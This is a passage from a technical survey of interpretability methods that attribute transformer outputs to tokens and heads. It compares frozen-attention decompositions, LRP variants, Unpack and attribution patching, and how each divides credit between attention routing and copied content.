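Value zeroing deals with one layer at a time, whereas *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) follows each token's content from the embeddings to the output. It splits the residual stream at every position into one part per input token and sends the parts through the network separately.

1. At the start, the vector at each position has only one nonzero part, which belongs to the token at that position.
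2. Each head moves the parts with the attention weights from the original run. The parts at position j arrive at position i multiplied by Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V.
3. Each rescaling step multiplies all the parts at a position by the factors from the original run.
4. In the feed-forward network, each neuron keeps its original activation, and the method divides its output among the parts. A part gets a larger share if it contributes more to the neuron's input.
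5. At the end, the method reads the logit of the chosen word off each part. These scores add up to the full logit.

The sum is exact, but it would be exact under any rule that divides a neuron's output into shares that add up to one. Hong and colleagues use a softmax. If one part contributes 2 to a neuron's input and three others contribute 0, the first gets about 71% of the output and each of the others gets about 10%, despite contributing nothing. The scores therefore depend on a convention even where routing plays no role.

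The scores are also measured against a baseline of zero. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts "Germany" from a sentence about an artist who lives in Berlin, and "artist" scores 1.14 while "The" scores 1.03. These are shares of the raw logit for "Germany", so we can't conclude from them that another profession would have lowered that logit, or that "artist" favoured "Germany" over "France". We could at least check the second claim by subtracting the scores for "France".

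Hong and colleagues also used the method to reduce the effect of misleading information. They gave models misleading text along with a question, traced a signal of untruthfulness inside the model back to individual tokens, and masked the tokens that contributed most. For Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model, the misleading text had reduced accuracy on one set of factual prompts from 58 to 10 percent. Masking raised it to 43 percent, compared with 26 percent for an earlier method that masks the same number of tokens. The new method did better than the earlier one in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and worse in the other two.

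### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Feed-forward networks are an obstacle because they stay nonlinear when attention is frozen. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace them with transcoders, which are wider networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to something recognisable, such as Polish surnames. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector d, which it writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activity.

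What position j contributes to a later feature at position i through one attention head is then

Aᵢⱼ × (e · W_O W_V xⱼ).

This is attention times value again, with the later feature's encoder vector in place of the vector that reads off the logit difference.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from such contributions by trying to work out what features in GPT-2 small do without reading any text that activates them. For one feature, they traced contributions from a semicolon at the current position and from an opening parenthesis, a surname and a year at earlier positions. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in lists of academic citations, then confirmed this by checking the texts that activated it most strongly.

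Dunefsky and colleagues also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. They found features in a late layer that respond to years in a certain range and favour later years, and an attention head in the previous layer that supplies the two digits. Their 100 prompts differ only in those digits, so it makes sense to study what the head copies. They acknowledge that their method treats attention patterns as fixed and doesn't address how the model computes them.

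In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build on this to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They replace the feed-forward layers with a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers. For each prompt, they then add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and the scales used in normalisation. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

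The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. If feature s at position j influences feature t at position i through one head, the edge between them is

zₛ × Aᵢⱼ × (eₜ · W_O W_V dₛ),

where zₛ is the activity of s. For example, an activity of 2, an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.5 give an edge of 0.9. A path through several heads has one attention weight and one OV matrix for each head. The full edge adds up all the paths from s to t that don't pass through another feature, including those that use only the residual stream.

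Freezing attention makes this attribution well defined because the input to t becomes a weighted sum. Each source adds the same amount regardless of which others are present, so there are no interaction effects to divide among them. If the attention weight could change, the contribution of s would depend on what else had changed, as in the four-position head. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but diverges from it further away.

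Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what freezing attention leaves out. Their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the letters D, A and G. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. They write that the graphs account for the information that moves between positions "but not why the model moved that information", and that on some prompts this makes the graphs essentially useless.

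The same limitation appears in models that generate images. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply transcoders to FLUX.1, a model that turns random noise into an image over several steps while text and image positions attend to one another. They save the attention weights at each step and split a feature's input into contributions that add up exactly, apart from a constant. At the first of four steps, 90 percent of the attribution came from the text and 10 percent from the image. By the last step, 95 percent came from the image. They acknowledge that their graphs show where information flows through attention "but not why the model attends there". The shift from text to image could therefore reflect a change in where the heads attend, what they copy, or both.

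### Scores with frozen attention, tests with free attention

Researchers check these scores by changing something and running the model again. They can freeze the attention patterns in the second run or let them change, and this choice determines what they can learn from the test.

| Study | Attention when scoring | What the test changes | Attention in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | frozen | removes input tokens | free |
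| Ameisen and colleagues | frozen | suppresses or amplifies features | frozen |
| Mazur and colleagues | frozen | suppresses or amplifies features | free |

If attention is frozen in both runs, the test can't detect anything that the graph missed about routing. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such a test is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge, because it measures the same linear effect again. Longer chains give them a real test. If the graph shows that feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but C might not follow. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Separately, they disturbed the frozen model and the original in the same way, with attention frozen in both. The two responded similarly one layer later but diverged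 over further layers. Routing can't have caused that divergence, so freezing attention isn't the only source of error in these graphs.

A test that lets attention change measures something closer to the total effect, so its result can differ from even an exact score computed with attention frozen. Suppose the other three positions of the four-position head each have value 2. On the clean prompt, the output is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, and the source's frozen-attention score with a zero baseline is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If we remove the source and let the softmax redistribute its attention, the output falls by only 0.8, to 2, because the total attention weight on the other positions rises from 0.2 to 1.

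Hong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama-2-13b-chat, using simple factual prompts and IOI sentences. Removing the tokens their method scored highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing the top tokens chosen by gradients or attention weights. When they kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well. The method is therefore good at finding tokens that are necessary for the right answer. But in an IOI sentence, removing the name that should be the answer will usually spoil the prediction. If this model solves the task as GPT-2 small does, the second mention of the other name works mainly through routing, so a frozen decomposition will probably give it a low score. A method can miss that influence and still do well on the test.

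Mazur and colleagues show that frozen graphs can nevertheless guide changes to a freely running model. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. The graph linked a feature that responds to red regions of the image to text features that associate the object with red. For eight objects in unusual colours, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of those text features. The requested colour then appeared in 82 percent of images, compared with 36 percent without any change and 56 percent when they suppressed the red feature alone. Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red feature gave 77 percent, which isn't significantly worse, but it destroyed the object more often (22 percent compared with 14 percent). So the graph helped them choose more precise changes. Because attention was free to change, though,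 these results don't show that the changes worked through the content paths in the graph.

The mismatch can also make failures hard to explain. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) automatically groups the features of an attribution graph by the concept they respond to. A June 2026 revision tests the groups by swapping one concept for another in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, suppressing the Indiana features and amplifying the Minnesota ones changed the answer from "Indianapolis" to the beginning of "Saint Paul". Across the revision's 44,596 runs, the labelled groups produced more successful swaps than random features for all four kinds of facts, but their swaps succeeded more than half the time for only two.

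Birardi's graphs freeze attention but the swaps leave it free. According to the revision, this difference "plausibly accounts for part of the residual miss rate", though how large a part is unknown. The groups, the graphs or the transcoders could also cause misses, as could the strength of the change, since adjusting it made many failed swaps succeed. Repeating the failed swaps with attention frozen would help to separate these causes. If a swap then succeeds, a change in attention had probably blocked it.

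### The case for freezing attention

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention as a standard way to divide the problem into two steps, first explaining the model's behaviour given its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. The first step is tractable because one backward pass through the frozen network gives all the edges into a node, and the edges are additive. If attention were not frozen, a researcher would also have to account for products of queries and keys in every head. Even with attention frozen, each graph for FLUX.1 takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

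Holding attention fixed also correctly measures something narrower, which is how much the content mattered given where the model attended. This measurement suits the example of the two digits in the sentence about the war, because the researchers wanted to know how the model uses a number it has read. It is not suited to finding which word to change to get a different answer.

If the score compares values with a baseline prompt, freezing attention leaves out exactly the pure routing effect, which is 0.6 for the four-position head. For a single head with a linear readout, a researcher can calculate this effect from two ordinary runs by multiplying each position's change in attention by its baseline value and summing the products. If the sum is close to zero, the frozen score is also a good estimate of the total effect.

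## Attribution methods that send credit through queries and keys

Freezing attention gives all the credit for a head's output to the content it copied and none to the tokens that determined where it attended. Several methods instead carry credit back through the attention weights to the queries and keys, so that those tokens can also get a score. Most of these methods use a single run on the clean prompt, so they need a rule for dividing credit for the output between the attention weights and the values.

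### Counting a product twice

Simple gradient methods multiply each input by its gradient, which assigns too much total credit when the output is a product. On the clean prompt, the source in the four-position head has attention 0.8 and value 3, so it contributes 2.4. The gradient is 3 with respect to the attention and 0.8 with respect to the value, so each factor receives 2.4 in credit. The total is 4.8, twice what the source contributed.

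The excess arises because gradient times input counts the interaction twice. The method in effect compares each factor with zero. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so both pure effects are zero and the whole 2.4 is interaction. Gradient times input gives each factor its total effect, which includes that interaction.

The same problem comes up one step earlier, because an attention score is a product of a query and a key. A method needs a rule for dividing the credit for each product between its factors so that the credits add up. The simplest rule is to freeze attention, which gives all the credit to the value.

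### Halves

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score, called relevance, backwards one layer at a time while keeping the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) extends the method to attention with two more rules.

The first rule divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors, which is the Shapley split with a baseline of zero. The second takes relevance back through the softmax. If Rₚ is the relevance that reaches the attention weight on position p, the score before the softmax receives

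sₚ × (Rₚ − Aₚ Σₘ Rₘ).

These amounts usually add up to less than the incoming relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a "bias" that is not attributed to any input, because a softmax gives every position some weight even when all the scores are zero.

We can apply both rules to the head that reads from Anna and Boris after the steering token "she". Suppose the two names have scores of 2.2 and 0 and values of +1 and −1. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the output is 0.8.

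1. The values receive half of the output, 0.4, made up of 0.45 for Anna and −0.05 for Boris.
2. The attention weights receive the other 0.4, in the same two amounts.
3. Anna's score receives 2.2 × (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.2. Boris's score is zero, so it receives nothing, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.2.
4. The query and the key divide Anna's 0.2 equally, so each receives 0.1.

Even if "she" supplied the entire query, it would receive a credit of only 0.1, although changing "they" to "she" raises the output by 0.8. That is still better than the 0 it receives with frozen attention. The credit for individual positions is less stable than the total. Adding 1 to both attention scores leaves the attention pattern unchanged, but Anna's score then receives a credit of 0.29 and Boris's receives −0.09.

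An older variant, CP-LRP, blocks the path through the attention weights and gives the whole 0.8 to the values. It comes from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP by removing tokens in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. For Llama 2-7B, the area was 2.50 with AttnLRP and 1.72 with CP-LRP on film reviews, and 10.93 and 7.85 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Gradient times input scored only 0.12 and 0.18. In a question-answering test on Mixtral, the most relevant token was part of the correct answer 96 percent of the time with AttnLRP and 50 percent with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94 and 91 percent.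 Achtibat and colleagues link the larger gap on Mixtral to its extra nonlinear parts, such as the softmax that chooses which feed-forward networks process each token, so the 46-point difference may not come from queries and keys alone.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached a different ranking with a different test. The test hid one token at a time from BERT, recorded how much the output changed, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Hiding a token lets the heads attend elsewhere, so the measured changes include routing effects. CP-LRP ignores routing, yet its scores matched these changes at least as well as AttnLRP's did, which suggests that errors in AttnLRP's softmax rule can outweigh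 the routing influence it captures. Blocking the softmax path helped most in the middle and later layers.

Some of the credit for routing may belong to tokens' positions rather than their identities. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers overlook positional encoding, the information about where each token is, and so lose its share of the relevance. This omission could matter most for routing, because in the IOI circuit the S-Inhibition Heads send mainly position information to the Name Movers' queries.

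### Adjustable weights

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the division between routing and content an explicit setting. The method, called Dual Path Attribution in an earlier version, works backwards from the vector used to read the target token's logit off the final residual stream.

1. Run the model once and save its attention patterns and other activations.
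2. Move the target vector back through each layer, so that at every position there is a vector that reads off how much that position's residual stream contributes to the logit.
3. At each attention head, combine three versions of the vector, which come back through the value, the query and the key, with weights μ_V + μ_Q + μ_K = 1.
4. Score each input token by the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. Score a head or neuron by the dot product of its output with the vector at its layer.

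With the attention weights fixed, the value path is linear and carries the vector back through the OV circuit. The query and key paths pass through the softmax, which Jantsch and colleagues replace with its slope at the clean prompt. In the earlier single-head notation, this slope is the derivative Aₚ(cₚ − Y). The query path multiplies the slope by the key at each attended position and sums the results. The key path multiplies the slope by the query at each position that reads from the key.

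The default gives half the credit to the value and a quarter each to the query and the key. AttnLRP reaches the same shares by halving twice, and the two methods give the same results for the head with the two names. Many recent models have feed-forward networks that multiply a content signal by a gate, and by default the method also splits the credit for that product equally between the signal and the gate.

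The softmax slope prevents credit from being conserved exactly. On 200 factual prompts, each layer lost about 2.3 percent of the credit. At the input, the gap between the summed scores and the target logit averaged 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. The scores are therefore better suited to ranking tokens than to dividing up the logit.

To test the rankings, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the top tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct answer. They then repeated the test, keeping only the top tokens. The totals below, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are the average probability in the second test minus the average in the first, so higher is better.

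| Task | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Average attention | Last-layer attention | Hong and colleagues' frozen method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 28.1 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 74.8 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| Film-review sentiment | 30.2 | 11.5 | 11.9 | −15.8 |

The method's lead is large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On questions about a passage, a plain average of attention weights does almost as well. However, the method did worse than average attention on film reviews with Llama-2-7B-Chat (26.3 compared with 31.9), and worse than the frozen method on factual completion with Qwen3-4B (15.8 compared with 20.5).

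The same kind of test on heads and neurons gave totals of 123.5 for factual completion and 86.9 for IOI. Totals can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can raise its probability above the original. Attribution patching, a gradient method, scored 81.4 and 84.4. Ranking heads by activation size alone scored 92.8 and 92.9, the highest IOI total of the three methods. Jantsch and colleagues think their method scored lower on IOI partly because it explains a single logit and so misses heads that work by suppressing competitors.

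Speed is a clearer advantage. Scoring the passage questions took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

### What the best weights depend on

Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weight on content. On factual prompts, token attribution did best with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on content, while component attribution peaked near 20 percent. They conclude that gates, queries and keys matter more for finding individual components. In further sweeps, they varied the attention and feed-forward weights separately.

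| Weight on content | Tokens, film reviews: both varied | Components, IOI: both varied | Components, IOI: attention only | Components, IOI: feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 84.1 | 54.1 | 144.4 |
| 20% | 24.8 | 113.0 | 60.5 | 148.6 |
| 50% | 38.3 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| 100% | 27.4 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 45.0 |

The balanced setting scores 38.3 on film reviews in this sweep but 30.2 in the main comparison, so only differences within the sweep are meaningful. On IOI, a low content weight works best because of the feed-forward gates. When only the attention weights vary, an even split is the best setting tested. The peak at 20 percent content weight is therefore not evidence that attention heads are four parts routing to one part content.

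Jantsch and colleagues then compared their scores with exact activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of the same Llama model, using 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the two methods agreed on every sign. Across all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. So the method reliably finds the important heads on this task. But the comparison covers only the effect of each head's whole output, so it doesn't test how the method divides credit between a head's routing and its content.

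### Equal thirds

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents Unpack, a gradient-free method that traces credit back from the target logit. It treats both attention heads and feed-forward layers as selecting from a set of values.

1. Give every component credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read from, according to what each one added to the head's output.
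3. Divide each position's credit into three equal parts, for the query, the key and the value.
4. Divide each part among the earlier components that built it. The key part, for example, goes to the components that wrote to the attended position, in proportion to what they added to the attention score.
5. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

Because step 3 doesn't use the slope of the softmax, credit doesn't disappear when attention is very sharp. But the shares don't depend on whether the routing made any difference. If both names in the earlier head had value +1, moving its attention between them would change nothing, yet two thirds of the credit would still go through the query and the key.

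| Rule | Values +1 and −1: content credit | Values +1 and −1: routing credit | Values +1 and +1: content credit | Values +1 and +1: routing credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unpack | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Replacing evenly divided attention with the clean pattern changes the output by 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. AttnLRP shows that routing has no effect in the second case, but it still assigns half of the credit to the bias instead of the values.

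Unpack's main advantage is that it labels every step of a route as query, key or value. Chen and colleagues checked these labels against the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For 100 prompts, they started from a group of heads in the circuit and ranked the earlier heads, excluding those in layer 0, that fed a particular input of that group.

| Reading heads | Input | Earlier heads | Median rank | Found in |
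|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | query | S-Inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name Movers | key | S-Inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| S-Inhibition | value | Duplicate Token | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition | value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | key | Previous Token | 3 | 98% |

Wang and colleagues had already established these connections by path patching, except for the one in the second row, which serves as a contrast. Unpack recovered them without a second prompt. This is good evidence that Unpack can identify which heads supply a given input, but it doesn't support the choice of equal thirds. All the candidates within one branch are multiplied by the same one third, so other weights would leave their order unchanged.

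Heads in layer 0 complicate the result. These heads took many of the top places when Chen and colleagues included them, and they kept their credit on matched prompts with three different names, where there is no repeated name to detect. Among the inputs to the S-Inhibition Heads, a Duplicate Token Head in layer 3 fell from 4.4 to 0.2 percent of the credit when the repetition was removed, while the strongest layer-0 head rose from 13.9 to 14.4 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 heads act like a bias term that contributes to every prompt.

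Such credit persists because Unpack compares contributions with zero rather than with a second prompt. But stable credit doesn't show that a head is irrelevant, because a head can contribute a similar amount on both prompts while carrying different information. Two of the layer-0 heads are Duplicate Token Heads that Wang and colleagues placed in the circuit. One lost a quarter of its credit and the other gained about a third.

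Unpack scored tokens slightly better than the other methods. On 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, the area between the two removal curves was 0.085 for Unpack, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. But Information Flow Routes, an earlier method that gives a token the same score whichever next word a researcher wants to explain, reached 0.084. A method can therefore do well on this test with little information about how a token affected the particular prediction.

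The second "John" in an IOI sentence is a more revealing case because it makes the model less likely to answer "John". Chen and colleagues measured its credit for "John" over "Mary" as a percentage of all positive credit, and got 26.2 with CP-LRP, 7.3 with Unpack and 2.1 with AttnLRP. The score should be negative. The methods that use queries and keys come closer to this, but all three scores are still positive. Chen and colleagues explain that the token also gets credit for copying its own name. They separate the two influences by comparing it with names in sentences without a repetition. In larger Pythia models, Unpack's score was sometimes clearly negative, reaching −39.6 at 1.4 billion parameters.

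### Saturated attention

Methods that use the slope of the softmax can understate the influence of the scores when almost all of a head's attention is on one position. A small change in the scores then barely moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could move all the attention elsewhere. The table shows this for the head with values +1 and −1, where closing the gap between the two scores would reduce the output to zero.

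| Gap between the scores | Attention on Anna | Real loss if the gap closes | Loss predicted from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The formula Aₚ(cₚ − Y) explains the pattern. When the head is nearly certain, the output almost equals the value at the favoured position, so the bracket is close to zero there, and the weight is close to zero at every other position. The routing effect grows as the head becomes more certain, but the estimate eventually shrinks to zero. AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation use the same slope, so they have the same weakness, but their scores don't vanish altogether because they still send credit through the values.

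The problem became important with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. To estimate the effect of putting a baseline activation into the clean run, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient on the clean prompt:

estimated effect = (baseline activation − clean activation) · gradient.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component, using only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too many to patch separately. But when they compared the estimates with exact patching, they found that the method had missed large effects from many queries and keys.

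Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query:

1. Save the query from the baseline run, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
2. Combine the baseline query with the clean keys to get the attention pattern they would produce.
3. Subtract the clean pattern, and multiply the difference by the gradient with respect to the attention weights.

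Suppose "she" gives Anna 0.99 of the attention and "they" gives each name 0.5. Ordinary attribution patching predicts that replacing the query for "she" with the baseline query for "they" will change the output by −0.09. With the correction, Anna's weight changes by −0.49 and Boris's by +0.49. Multiplying these changes by the values +1 and −1 and adding the results gives −0.98, which is exactly right because nothing nonlinear follows the attention weights in this head. The correction for keys works the same way, except that each key affects every later position that could attend to it. Correcting all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

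In a test on Pythia-12B, this correction recovered most of the missed effects. Kramár and colleagues also addressed a second cause of misses, which occurs when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either can hide the component. They repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the results.

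*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a later method, instead freezes attention patterns, so no credit passes through queries and keys. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Its rules also freeze normalisation and halve the credit at feed-forward gates to avoid "spurious doubling". On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, its estimates for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

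This greatly improves estimates of what feed-forward layers do, but it doesn't solve the problem of queries and keys. With attention frozen, an S-Inhibition Head gets no credit for redirecting the Name Movers. The experiments of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cover the residual stream and the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, so they don't test queries and keys separately. The high correlation shows that a method can leave out influence through queries and keys and still predict most of the large effects of feed-forward layers.

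### Conventions rather than estimates

Fixed shares such as one half or one third divide an interaction. They can't estimate pure or total effects, because those effects depend on a baseline prompt that the methods don't use.

The head with the two names has a clean output of 0.8. If the baseline replaces "she" with "they", the output rises from 0 to 0.8 and the whole effect is routing. If the baseline instead keeps "she" and the attention pattern but replaces the names with words whose values are 0, the output rises by the same amount, but the whole effect is content. Both comparisons share the same clean run, so any method that uses only the clean run must produce the same attribution for both. Attribution patching avoids this limitation by using activations from both prompts. With the softmax correction, its result for a query estimates a specific effect, so it can be right or wrong.

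Even if everyone agreed to use zero as the baseline and to share credit equally, the shares would depend on how a program groups its multiplications. You and colleagues give the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, repeated halving gives the factors 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any factor to zero removes the whole 24 in either order. You and colleagues also trained a small image classifier whose attention has no softmax, so it can multiply queries, keys and values in either order with the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Giving each factor one third would make the shares in a three-factor product independent of the order, but that rule would still be a choice.

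Fixed shares also favour short routes. A route through the values of three successive heads keeps all of its credit under frozen attention, but only one eighth if each head gives half the credit to its values, and one twenty-seventh if each gives a third. With halves or thirds, the credit shrinks at every head regardless of how much the route matters.

Defenders of these methods can argue that a convention is acceptable if it predicts well, and these methods often do. Layer-wise Target Propagation found most of the heads that matter in exact patching. In its film-review sweep, dividing credit evenly between routing and content produced much better rankings than giving all the credit to either one. Unpack's separate scores for one component's influence on another predicted the damage from cutting the connection between them, with average within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 across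 five Pythia models.

That evidence is a good reason to use the methods to choose which tokens or heads to examine first, but it is much weaker support for how they divide credit between routing and content. Unpack's connection scores come from a step before the credit is divided into thirds, so they would be the same however it was divided. Tests that remove tokens do depend on the division, but they check only each token's combined score. If one token supplies both the key and the value, a method can move credit from one path to the other without changing that score much, so the test result will hardly change. To check the division, a researcher has to change the queries and keys without changing the values, then compare the effect with the credit the method assigned to each path.

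## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to one position rather than another, a researcher has to find out which information at the query position matched information at the key position. Giving the query and the key fixed shares of the credit doesn't identify that information. The attention score that enters the softmax is a good place to look for it, because the score breaks down exactly into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

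### A score as a sum over pairs

If we write W_QK for the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the score that a head at position i gives to position j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d.

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each residual-stream vector when the other is held fixed. If xᵢ is a sum of three parts and xⱼ is a sum of four, multiplying out gives twelve terms that add up exactly to the score.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, get these parts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few feature vectors, each multiplied by the feature's activity, plus a constant bias. The part of the original vector that it fails to reproduce is the error. Multiplying out the score then gives several kinds of terms, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attributions:

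- A query feature a with a key feature b contributes zₐ z_b (vₐᵀ W_QK v_b) / √d, where z is a feature's activity and v its vector.
- The query bias with a key feature shows which tokens the head tends to attend to, whatever the query position contains.
- A query feature with the key bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels it.
- Any term that includes an error is a part of the score that the features don't explain.

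These rules are exact for the simplest type of attention head. Many recent models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so W_QK changes with the distance between the two tokens.

For the prompt about Anna and Boris, suppose that two pairs of features contribute to the scores at the final "in".

| Feature at the final "in" | Feature at the attended position | "Rome" | "Paris" | Each of the other 11 positions |
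|---|---|---|---|---|
| a city comes next | city | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| about Boris | Boris's city | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | | 6.2 | 4 | 0 |

The first pair explains why the head attends to cities, and the second explains why it prefers "Rome" to "Paris".

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) makes a similar split in an appendix, after subtracting the average activation at each position. Terms combining a specific query with the average key were usually almost uniform across positions, so they had little effect after the softmax. In one example text, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other, which gives some hope that short lists of pairs can explain a score.

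### Head loadings

QK attributions explain one head's score for one pair of positions, but a prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 such pairs for every head. To decide which to examine, Kamath and colleagues return to attribution graphs, whose edges show how much one feature contributes to another with attention frozen. They calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the loading of a head is

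zₛ zₜ × (vₜ · W_O W_V vₛ) × Aᵢⱼ,

with that head's own matrices and attention weight. This is again attention times value, so a head loading is a content score. It identifies the heads that carried the content, and the QK attributions of those heads then explain why they attended there.

Head loadings are hard to compute in the original attribution graphs because an edge can skip many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path through one layer can use one of the heads or none. That gives 13 options per layer, or about 138 billion routes through ten layers, before counting the positions a route could visit.

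Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but no edge contains a chain of heads. They also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but the errors built up across layers until they dominated the attributions. The residual-stream method has a drawback too, because edges that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

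### Why the model repeats "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that name.

The QK attributions explain two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the previous word. Heads therefore attended to "Aunt" and copied the information that the name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", the important heads gave higher attention scores to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular, so they attended to "Sally". This is an induction mechanism like the one in small models, but it matches on the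 kind of person as well as on the exact token.

Several matches can contribute to a score independently. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt. Summarizing the score as "the head attends to aunts" would leave out the match involving "Mary".

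*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study of heads in the same model, describes a head that matched rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The feature pair that contributed most to the attention score combined a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break exactly as an ordinary induction head would, so all of its flexibility was in the routing.

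To test their account of the "Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores. They left those heads' values unchanged. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that these features affect the answer through routing, since the same heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

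They had to change many heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They attribute the need for so many changes to self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when the altered heads stop doing so. The comparison supports this explanation because freezing the patterns prevents exactly that response.

### Choosing an answer

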